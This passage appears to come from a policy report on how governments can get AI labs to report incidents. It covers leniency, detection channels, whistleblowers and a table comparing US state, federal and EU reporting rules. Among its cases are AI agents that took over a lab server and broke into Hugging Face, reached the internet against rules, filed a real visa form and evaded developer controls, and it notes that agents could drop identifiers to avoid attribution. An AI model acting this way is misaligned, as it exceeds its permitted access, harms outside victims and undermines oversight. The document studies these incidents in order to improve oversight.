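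The task force's meeting on 12 November supports the narrower reading. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) says that Emil Michael reported progress on standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Separately, the group discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Only the second topic involved legal protection. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent, says instead that the task force advised agencies to limit liability for AI companies that report. The post misdates the meeting to 14 November and is weaker evidence than the accounts based on Reuters.

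The difference matters because a lab can be the victim of an incident, its source, or both.

| Report | The reporting company's role | Does the memorandum seem to cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face reports intruders in its systems | Victim | Yes |
| A lab reports that an outsider copied its weights | Victim | Probably |
| OpenAI reports that its agents took over its own server | Victim and source | Unclear |
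| OpenAI reports that its agents broke into Hugging Face | Source | Unclear, and doubtful on the narrower reading |
| A lab reports software flaws that its model found | Finder | Probably |
| A lab reports that its model has a dangerous capability | Neither victim nor source | Probably not, since nothing has happened yet |

Another gap concerns compulsory reports. The memorandum covers voluntary sharing, including incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. If agencies protect only voluntary reports, a lab that obeys a reporting law could get less protection than one that volunteers something minor. EPA avoids this by offering leniency for violations that companies must report by law.

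#### Whether the 2015 Act is in force

The administration wants to build on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. News reports conflict on whether the Act still applies. Stan writes in the December article that Congress let the Act's protections lapse in January. 정 writes that they expired for a time in 2025 and now run until 11 December 2026.

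The Act was in force when the administration issued the memorandum. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), Public Law 119-103, approved on 2 September 2026, extended the Act to 11 December. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives the same end date, and Constantin, writing in November for the same outlet as Stan, also described the Act as about to expire. Stan's account probably refers to an earlier lapse and misses the later renewal.

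The memorandum came four days before the Act it builds on was due to expire. A coalition of 35 industry groups has asked Congress to extend the Act's protections until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Short extensions make it hard for companies to plan, but the Act rightly continues to protect information that a company shared before the end date.

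Renewing the Act wouldn't solve the labs' main problem, which is liability for the incident itself. The Act protects the sharing of threat indicators, such as the address of a hacker's server, and of defensive measures. If a lab's agent broke into someone's system, the Act would protect the lab for sharing the address the agent used, but the victim could still sue over the intrusion.

#### What a memorandum can't promise

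A president can direct federal agencies but can't cancel state law. A state attorney general could still sue a lab that had reported an incident to the federal government, and so could the people harmed by it. Foreign governments aren't bound by a president's promise either, so the European Commission could fine a lab for an incident that every US agency had forgiven.

In August the administration issued a different memorandum, on private companies that carry out cyber operations against criminals. *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, concluded that immunity for a company that damaged an innocent party's systems would probably require legislation. The same reasoning applies to a lab whose agent has damaged someone else's systems.

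Congress could pass such a law, but it would have to decide how much victims should give up. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy group EPIC, opposes a Senate proposal to limit both liability and state enforcement at a time when AI is adding to the threats to people's data. Its objection is strongest against blanket immunity and weaker against a law that restricts what officials may do with a report but lets victims claim compensation using other evidence.

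This administration or a later one can also withdraw the memorandum. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty. If a lab reports an incident from December 2026, an agency could still seek a penalty in December 2031, almost three years into the next presidential term. A lab therefore needs a promise that will still hold after the officials who made it have left office.

### Six ways to make a promise

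Governments can make a promise harder to break by changing who has the power to undo it.

| Means, from weakest to strongest | Example | How the government can undo it | What it costs in flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | The task force's October statement | Another speech | Almost nothing |
| Memorandum | The safe-harbour memorandum of December 2026 | A new memorandum | Little; agencies have to change course again |
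| Published criteria | EPA's nine conditions | The agency publishes new ones | Some; officials have to explain exceptions |
| Written determination for a named company | Stolt-Nielsen's agreement | The agency has to show a breach if a court reviews it | The agency gives up one case, perhaps before it knows all the facts |
| Regulation | The FAA's ban on using pilots' reports to punish them | A public rule-making process, which courts can review | Changes can take years |
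| Statute with judicial review | Denmark's law on aviation reports | A vote in the legislature | Mistakes can last until legislators agree to correct them |

The ranking reflects legal strength, but other things also make a promise believable. EPA has kept the same nine conditions since 2000 under presidents of both parties, although no statute requires it to. The Antitrust Division's criteria have been less stable. The Department of Justice has marked its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2008) as rescinded, and Faegre Drinker's *DOJ Updates Answers to Frequently Asked Questions About Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2017) describes a general trend towards narrower protection. A later version requires companies to report promptly once they discover a violation, according to JD Supra. The change may well encourage faster reports, but a company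 that took six months to investigate under the old criteria could no longer qualify.

A statute's durability depends on its terms. The 2015 Act has the strongest legal form in the table, but it is less certain to last than EPA's policy because Congress keeps renewing it for short periods. The timing of judicial review also matters. If a court can hear a lab's case only after officials have cancelled its contracts, the lab may go bankrupt before it wins.

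A written determination can protect one company better than a regulation because it settles that company's own case. But a company normally has to confess before it receives one. Antitrust officials reduce the risk of confessing first with a "marker", which holds a company's place in the queue for leniency while it investigates. To get a marker, the company's lawyer has to name the client and its industry, describe the conduct in general terms, and say there is some sign of a crime. A full admission comes later. The antitrust division used to grant brief anonymous markers in limited cases, but JD Supra reports that it appears to have stopped.

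A marker could fix the date of a lab's report, though labs don't need a place in a queue. A lab would file a few lines saying that it had found a possible access breach, and officials would confirm in writing which protections applied before the lab handed over its logs. This would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited 29 days to finish its inquiry before it told the Australian government. Filing a marker shouldn't delay the warning to a victim.

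### When to keep discretion

A promise of leniency should never take away officials' power to protect people from an ongoing danger. If a lab reports that thieves have its weights or that an agent is still loose on the internet, the government may have to order the lab to stop a test or withdraw a product. But such an order can cost a lab more than a fine, so labs will fear it unless the law requires it to end when the danger does. Officials should also have to show that they would have issued the same order if they had learned of the danger from someone else.

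Discretion is also worth keeping while officials are learning what AI incidents look like. A legislature drafting a list of reportable events in 2025 would probably not have thought of a model that files visa applications because a practice form failed to load. It makes sense for a statute to fix the protections and for an agency to update the list of incidents by regulation. The agency can then add new kinds of incident without reopening the question of whether labs that report them are protected.

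Deliberate wrongdoing is a harder case. Suppose that 5 of 100 incidents involve labs that knowingly switched off a safeguard, and that punishing each of them is worth 50 to society, or 250 in all. If officials alone decide which labs acted deliberately, 30 of the 95 honest labs might stay silent for fear of a mistaken accusation. If society loses 10 for each missing report, it loses 300 in all, more than the 250 it gains from punishment. If an independent judge has to decide before any punishment takes effect, perhaps only 10 honest labs stay silent. The loss then falls to 100, so the power to punish is worth keeping.

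Officials can safely keep the discretion to impose penalties below a published maximum, since a lab can plan for the maximum. They would still have to publish their reasons, because otherwise they could reserve the lower penalties for labs they like.

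## Finding the incidents that labs do not report

A lab may fully believe a promise of leniency and still not report an incident, because leniency matters little to a company that doesn't expect to be caught. At a detection probability of 0.05 and a penalty of 100 for concealment, the leniency ceiling was zero. Better detection raises the ceiling, but the government has to improve detection without making sanctions erratic.

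### Why inspected factories confess more

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), a study of facilities' use of EPA's Audit Policy, found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if EPA or a state had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them, or included them in a "compliance incentive program". This is the opposite of what we would expect if punishment simply taught companies to hide violations. Facilities were also more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

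In a compliance incentive programme, the regulator warns a group of companies that closer scrutiny is coming. Toffel and Short quote a letter that urged small steel mills to report violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections of minimills". The letter offered leniency and raised the risk of detection without accusing any company. An AI regulator could similarly announce in January that it will examine every lab's cybersecurity test logs from April, and accept reports at the published discount until then.

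In Stafford's data on hazardous-waste sites, a typical site that had not been inspected for five years had about a 0.02% chance of disclosing a violation in 2001. The chance was roughly double, though still only about 0.04%, at an otherwise similar site that had been inspected in that time. A state law that spared disclosers civil penalties made about as much difference.

A weakness of these comparisons is that inspectors go where they expect violations, and sites with more violations have more to disclose. Sites with a detected violation in the previous five years were about 20 times as likely to disclose as sites without one, and fear of inspectors is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

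By contrast, *Corporate self-policing and the environment* (Stretesky, 2006) found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had not used the policy and whose violations had come to light anyway. But regulators probably caught many companies in the second group by inspecting them, so that group had probably been inspected unusually often, which could hide an effect. An earlier study by Stretesky and Gabriel also compared disclosers with companies that regulators had caught, but it found that disclosers tended to come from industries and regions with many inspections.

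On balance, the evidence favours Short and Toffel and undermines the view that punishment always leads to concealment. That view is too simple because the penalty for confessing discourages reports, while the chance of being caught encourages them. EPA's enforcement raised that chance, and its published policy kept the penalty for confessing low.

None of these studies tested erratic or political enforcement. If a government sent inspectors to a lab because its chief executive had criticised a minister, the inspection would make concealment riskier, but the lab would also learn that officials might use a confession against it. Governments can avoid this by choosing which labs to inspect by lottery or by published criteria. A lab then knows what the penalty will be if inspectors find something, but not whether they will come, and the driving survey suggested that this doubt about detection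 helps the government.

### Hacks that companies kept quiet

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied public companies that hid cyberattacks. They could see only attacks that eventually became public, so they separated those that companies had disclosed from those that companies had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), covers attacks from 2010 to 2015.

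Companies that immediately disclosed an attack lost an average of 0.3% of their share value within three days and 0.72% within a month. Companies whose hidden attacks were later discovered lost 1.5% and 3.56% over the same periods. The researchers conclude that companies hide their more severe attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, but the hidden attacks were also more severe by the companies' own damage estimates and by an index based on the type of data, the number of records stolen and the source of the breach.

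They also estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. This is a measure of how suspicious investors are of a silent company, not of the chance that they will discover the truth. The share-price falls are enough to reproduce it, using Dye's model of companies that hide bad news:

1. Suppose the damage from attacks is spread evenly from zero upwards, and managers disclose every attack below some cut-off. Disclosed attacks cost 0.72% on average, so the cut-off is twice that, or 1.44%.
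2. A company exactly at the cut-off loses 1.44% by disclosing.
3. If it stays silent, investors mark its shares down by the chance that it is hiding an attack times the average damage from a hidden attack, 3.56%.
4. The two losses are equal when that chance is 1.44 ÷ 3.56, or about 40%.

Making outsiders more suspicious of silence can therefore lead labs to report more incidents, even if nobody gets better at finding them. If the government published how many intrusions labs typically find per million test runs, outsiders would expect a large lab that reported none to explain why.

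The study also found that companies were more likely to disclose if they had stronger governance or more stock analysts following them. The finding about analysts fits the evidence from factories, because analysts make discovery more likely. The role of lawsuits is less clear. The researchers think companies mostly stay silent to avoid being sued, yet companies in high-tech industries, which they treat as having a high risk of lawsuits, disclosed more. Legal risk could both discourage and encourage disclosure, because victims and investors can sue whether a company discloses a problem or someone else discovers it. But industry is a crude measure of legal risk, and Bourveau and colleagues found that companies disclosed more when that risk fell.

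### Uber and the penalty for hiding

A penalty for concealment has to influence the people who decide whether to conceal. The best-known attempt to punish one of them is the prosecution of Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer. In 2016 hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025) describes how the theft was handled as a "bug bounty" case. Companies normally pay such bounties to people who find and report security flaws. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements.

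The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber at the time. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and concealing it. He received three years' probation in 2023. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in March 2025, then amended its opinion and refused to rehear the case in November (*USA v. Sullivan*, 2025). A March 2026 filing at the Supreme Court reproduces the Ninth Circuit's opinion, so the case continued after that refusal.

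Sullivan was convicted of obstruction, which requires an official proceeding to obstruct, and misprision, which requires somebody to have committed a felony. Being hacked and staying silent would not have been enough. An executive who paid a thief of model weights to keep quiet could be in much the same position as Sullivan. But if a lab's AI agent broke into another company, it is unclear whether any person committed a felony that an executive could conceal, and a dangerous capability involves no crime at all. Governments therefore need a specific duty to report misbehaviour by AI or dangerous capabilities if they want to punish concealment of them.

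Prosecuting individuals can encourage either early reporting or defensive silence. The executive in the earlier example preferred silence because its expected loss was 6 (0.3 × 20), compared with 10 for reporting. Adding a personal penalty of 50 for concealment raises the expected loss from silence to 21 (0.3 × 70), so the executive now prefers to report.

But suppose the executive has already hidden the incident for a month when the law's meaning becomes clear. If the penalty applies to anyone who has ever concealed an incident, confessing now costs 60, while continued silence still costs 21. The penalty would have prompted an early report, but it now discourages the executive from reporting. The law can fix this by dropping the personal penalty for anyone who reports before an investigation starts. It could still fine the company more for each day of delay.

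Personal liability can also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024) calls Sullivan's case the first in which the government charged a corporate official over the handling of a hack, and says it raised questions about how companies will handle breaches and reporting. A security chief who thinks prosecutors might mistake a slow inquiry for a cover-up may write less down or avoid asking what the logs contain. One case can't show how common this is. Prosecutors can limit this effect by charging people only for clear acts of concealment, such as deleting logs, lying to investigators or paying a witness to stay silent.

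Personal liability has another advantage if the law spares the first person to report a cover-up. Everyone involved would then have to worry that someone else would report it first, much as cartel members do.

### Victims, researchers and testers

Outsiders who hold their own evidence are the most useful source of detection, because a lab can't make them less likely to find an incident by searching its own logs less. Victims, for example, can catch model misbehaviour if they recognise it. GovAI recommends that governments require more reliable "agent attribution", ways to trace an agent's actions back to whoever runs it. If Claude's false murder tip had carried an identifier that the police could look up, they could have called Anthropic in July. But an agent that has escaped its limits might drop its identifier, so attribution would work better for careless agents than for evasive ones.

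Independent researchers can find traces that agents leave on the public internet. Turner, Scorah and Koch write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. They campaign on behalf of AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral, but GovAI also lists independent research among the ways recent incidents came to light. Independent researchers can't see events that stay on a lab's own servers.

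Outside evaluators such as METR may find dangerous capabilities and near misses that leave no trace elsewhere, because they examine models or investigate incidents with a lab's permission. In September, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give evaluators access like that of employees. Labs that signed the White House accord that month committed to working with an external auditor or evaluator.

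An evaluator does little to make concealment riskier for a lab if it may share its findings only with that lab. In the Gemini case, Irregular notified the labs, but the public learned of the intrusions from a newspaper weeks later. Evaluators also depend on labs for future access, which gives them a reason to be tactful. A law could let evaluators send serious findings directly to the body that receives incident reports, and forbid labs from ending their access in retaliation.

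Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute staff who tested Mythos 5, can report what they find to the government without anyone's permission. They are the best outside check on dangerous capabilities, but they can test only the models that labs give them, and they would rarely notice a theft of model weights. A right to test models that labs use only internally would have covered OpenAI's prototype. Even with that right, testing can't be the only check, because a few hundred test runs may not reveal an ability that appears under unusual conditions.

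GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. These would help uncover other incidents too. Several of the 2026 incidents surfaced because a lab reviewed old test runs after a different incident, and an outside investigator with access to the same records could find anything the lab preferred to leave out.

### Logs that labs can't rewrite

A reported figure can change a lot once the people who report it no longer control it, as happened with air pollution in China. City officials there reported local pollution to the central government until it introduced automatic monitoring. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 654 stations just before and just after the day each one switched over. Nothing else would have made actual pollution jump on exactly those days, so a sudden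 rise would mean that the earlier figures had been too low. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

Underreporting was widespread. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) notes that readings rose in more than 70% of the 123 cities, though the increase was statistically significant in only 33. Residents also began searching online more often for face masks and air filters, so the false figures had probably kept some of them from protecting themselves.

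The officials in this study were local administrators whose superiors relied on their figures, not companies hiding their own violations. But like labs, they reported on matters that reflected on them, and the government couldn't easily check what they reported. The increase came on the day of the switch, so gradual changes in penalties or attitudes can't explain it.

For AI, the equivalent is a log that the lab can't edit without being detected. GovAI recommends that governments specify which data labs must preserve. A lab could also lodge a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body. The fingerprint would protect trade secrets because it reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it would no longer match the log if someone later changed or deleted an entry. This would make it hard to falsify the record of an incident, including when the lab first noticed it.

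Incidents can still be hard to find when the evidence has been preserved. A pollution monitor produces a number that anyone can read, whereas even Anthropic's large July search of its own transcripts missed an intrusion. An outside examiner would need to sample. If it examined one in five of a lab's test programmes, chosen by lottery, and spotted half of the hidden incidents in them, it would catch one in ten of the lab's hidden incidents.

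Logs should record what agents do, including the commands they run and the systems they connect to, as well as any reasoning they write down. Turner, Scorah and Koch point out that OpenAI's own paper on GPT-6 Astra describes the model as harder to monitor. An examiner who relied on such a model's written reasoning could miss an incident that a list of its network connections would reveal.

### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

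Employees are the only people who might know about every kind of incident, including those that harm no one outside the lab. Whether they speak up depends partly on what happens to colleagues who do. In October 2026, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

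The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for METR, one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident, and says he was told that the problem was how he handled those communications. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an error by OpenAI's IT department and reported it within minutes. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

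The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A lab has good reason to control who shares its secrets, and even a well-meant disclosure could expose a security weakness. But OpenAI had just promised to work with outside evaluators, and it hasn't published evidence of what the three did wrong. Other employees know that people lost their jobs but, like labs facing an erratic government, can't tell which conduct to avoid, so the cautious response is to tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing rules on what staff may tell an evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases.

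The law offers only partial protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 and usually called SB 53, forbids labs from retaliating against employees who raise concerns internally, with the state's attorney general or with a federal authority. It covers only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger connected with a catastrophic risk. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

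These terms leave large gaps. The listed recipients don't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the Act wouldn't clearly protect someone punished for telling METR too much. An engineer outside the safety teams may not qualify. Most near misses wouldn't amount to a specific danger of catastrophe. General whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report a breach of the law, which doesn't help when the law didn't require the lab to report the incident.

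From August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive was due to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, proposed national protection for people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. The simplest improvement would be to protect any employee or contractor who tells the designated authority about an incident that the lab must report, or about a near miss. The protection should apply even if the person is honestly mistaken.

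Publicity can also encourage employees to report violations. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) examines press releases in which the US workplace-safety regulator named facilities that had broken its rules. A cut-off determined which violations got a press release, so similar cases on either side of it could be compared. After a press release, tips from employees at nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%. The increase was larger where employees had stronger legal protection and where the regulator did less monitoring. The additional tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

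A 15% increase in tips is useful but modest. If tips gave a hidden incident a 10% chance of being discovered, 15% more tips would raise that chance to about 11.5%. The regulator also publicised violations of established rules. If officials instead used press releases to attack labs that had come forward, they might get a few more tips but far fewer reports from labs.

### What would still stay hidden

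| Channel | Access breach | Model misbehaviour | Dangerous capability | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims and other third parties | Rarely, unless a thief uses or sells the copy | Often, if they recognise it | No, until someone uses it | Rarely |
| Independent researchers | Rarely | Sometimes, if it leaves public traces | In released models | Rarely |
| Outside evaluators | Sometimes, during an investigation | Yes, within their access | Yes, within their access | Sometimes |
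| Government testers | Rarely | During their own tests | Yes, in models they receive | During their own tests |
| Required logs | Yes, if they record access to weights | Yes, if someone looks | Only if a test brings it out | Yes, if someone looks |
| Employees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No single channel has to be very likely to expose an incident. Suppose a contractor has copied a lab's weights, and an examiner of the logs, an employee and an outside security firm each have an independent 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The base-case lab then expects to lose 27 by staying silent, slightly more than the 25 it would lose by reporting. In practice the channels are not fully independent, because a lab can weaken several at once by confining an incident to a few people who avoid written records.

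Dangerous capabilities are the hardest to expose from outside the lab, because there is no victim and the evidence may be a few test results that only specialists understand. An employee who wants to speak up may not be sure there is anything to disclose, because colleagues can honestly disagree about whether a capability is dangerous. A lab can also avoid finding out about a dangerous capability by not testing for it.

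Near misses are often visible in the logs, but they look unimportant until something worse happens. If OpenAI's agents had gone no further after the June alert, probably nobody outside the company would have heard about the alert. A heavy penalty for concealing near misses would be almost impossible to enforce and would mostly frighten people who had made a reasonable judgement. Protected reporting, like the kind NASA offers pilots, suits these events better.

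Governments can make dangerous capabilities harder to hide by requiring routine reports. Suppose every lab had to run a fixed set of tests each quarter on its most capable models, including those it uses only internally, and file all the results. A missing report would be obvious at once. To hide a dangerous ability that the tests had revealed, the lab would have to submit false results, and several employees would probably know they were false. Executives who might choose not to volunteer a worrying result would have much more to fear from signing a false one.

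## How current and proposed AI reporting rules compare

Of the main rules that require frontier developers to report incidents, only California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are in force. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the federal rules are still proposals in Congress. The American columns of the table come from the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The last column covers the SAFE AI Act, which has no bill text yet. Its sponsors announced an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs,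 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Bill introduced July 2026 | Outline, November 2026 |
| Trigger | Injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the lab | Same | Same | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | As in the states, but stolen weights and loss of control count without injury | Not in the announcement |
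| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours; 24 hours | Not in the announcement |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | Not in the announcement |
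| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly sales | $1 million per violation per day | Civil penalties, no amount |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect trade secrets | Only staff who need to know | Not in the announcement |
| Leniency for self-reporting | None | None | None | No fixed discount | None | Not in the announcement |
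| Limits on officials | Penalty cap; Attorney General must sue | Same | Same | Penalty cap; court review | Penalty cap; emergency orders expire | "Due process" promised |

All four American texts apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Labs have no duty under them to report an incident with a smaller model, however serious, and outsiders can't easily check which models exceed the threshold because labs rarely publish how much computing they used. Developers also keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models over time. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, so the department couldn't change it to cover these models.

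New York and Illinois also limit penalties by size, fining only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A start-up with a very capable model and revenue below that threshold would have to report incidents but would face no penalty under either law for failing to do so.

Other US laws happen to cover some AI incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). All 50 states also require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. Neither duty depends on whether a model misbehaved, so a lab that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and nobody lost money.

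Labs also can't be sure which rules will still apply in two years. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, went to two House committees (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the bill has a clause that would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers, aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act instead want a federal minimum that states can exceed.

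### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. It covers:

- access to, theft of or changes to model weights, without permission, that result in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
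- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it

California passed its law to learn about dangerous AI incidents, but the law didn't require a report of the best-known one, the Hugging Face intrusion. GovAI reports that California officials said the intrusion fell below the state's threshold, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the law's definition.

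Narrow definitions do spare labs from having to guess how officials will interpret the law and from sending them thousands of oddities from test runs. A lab whose agent has filled out the wrong web form, for example, can be confident that California doesn't require a report.

But if the definition is based on harm, a lab can't tell whether it must report an incident until the harm has happened. Suppose a contractor copies a lab's weights in January, and in April a criminal uses the copy to attack a hospital and a patient dies. The lab's duty to report arises only in April, when a warning can no longer help the patient. In January, the lab can't know whether it will ever have to report, because that depends on how the copy is used.

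The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require harm, and it depends on two difficult judgements. OpenAI's agents took over an internal server during a cybersecurity test designed to make them attack computers, and it is debatable whether that test was also "designed to elicit" deception of the developer. A lab would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it didn't.

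The EU's definition has a similar problem. Fischer and Presta note that the Hugging Face intrusion caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The voluntary code of practice explicitly covers such breaches, including the theft of model weights.

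The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. This would have covered more of the 2026 cases, but the bill's list of definitions omits "loss of control". For example, Anthropic's model submitted a real visa form when it couldn't load the practice one. Its developers hadn't intended this, but they could have switched the model off at any time. Lawyers could disagree about whether that was a loss of control or a badly designed test. Because the penalty is up to $1 million a day, a cautious lab would report it and hundreds of similar events.

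A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would let the Commerce Department set the thresholds for reporting. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that the bill covers dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, and that the department would consult developers and other experts before setting the thresholds. The department could update the thresholds as it learned more, but labs could not plan for the rule until the department published them.

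A reporting trigger can be broad and predictable if it depends on facts that a lab can check on the day of an incident. The October 2026 guidance from three federal agencies is a step toward such a trigger, because it separates control incidents from cybersecurity incidents by their source and target rather than by how much harm follows.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, offer a way to decide how early a duty should start. They distinguish four stages, which the Hugging Face case illustrates:

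1. A hazard is a condition in the system, such as a model that will break rules to finish a task.
2. A situation exposes the hazard to the outside world, as when a test environment has a route to the internet.
3. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. OpenAI's agents reached the internet against the rules in May, apparently without hurting anyone.
4. A harm event is one that did cause harm, such as the intrusion in July.

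State laws mostly apply at the fourth stage, and only to very serious harm. A better rule would require a report whenever someone copies weights without permission, or a model enters or changes an outside system that the model's operator had no right to use. It could have labs report near misses in a periodic list, since they will always have to judge whether an event "could have" caused harm, and a heavy penalty for judging wrongly would leave them guessing again.

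### When the clock starts

Reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in how long they run. California gives labs 15 days from "discovering" an incident, but the law doesn't define that word. A lab could argue that it discovers an incident only when its inquiry ends, which is close to OpenAI's explanation for its delay in Australia. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the lab learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a long inquiry doesn't postpone the deadline.

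New York's text is less clear about when the reporting deadline starts. It gives a lab 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from having grounds for a reasonable belief that one has. A determination normally comes after the belief, so a lab might claim the later date. The new office in the Department of Financial Services could use its power to make rules to specify that the earlier date counts.

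No rule in the next table required a report of the Medicare case. The dates show when a report would have been due if each rule had required one. They are counted from 12 August, by which time OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident.

| Rule | Report due | Days before OpenAI's email of 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Illinois, FRONTIER Act (72 hours) | 15 August | 26 |
| EU code, for cybersecurity breaches (5 days) | 17 August | 24 |
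| Moran's bill (7 days) | 19 August | 22 |
| California (15 days) | 27 August | 14 |

Every deadline would have brought the news forward by at least two weeks, so for the Australian government, having a duty to report mattered more than the exact deadline. The deadline mattered more in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI recognised on 5 July that something had compromised its internal server. A 72-hour report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face, and a 15-day report on 20 July, a week after they had finished. An early report might not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI's responders saw signs that resembled an outside attack and might have described it that way. But officials could have asked why the company had already resumed its tests.

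Short deadlines are realistic because the first report is small. The three state laws require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and a lab can amend the report later. Requiring the reasons is a poor choice, though, because a lab may have to write that its model has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes that these laws create no new right to sue, but incident reports may be used as evidence in negligence cases. Officials would get the same information if the form asked only for the facts and they decided themselves whether the incident qualified.

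None of the American rules compared here, current or proposed, requires a lab to notify the victim of an incident. If an incident threatens lives, the lab must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority might warn the people in danger. If an AI agent stole a company's passwords, the company would have to rely on the lab to tell it voluntarily, or on a data-breach law if personal information leaked.

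### What the penalties and recipients do to the decision

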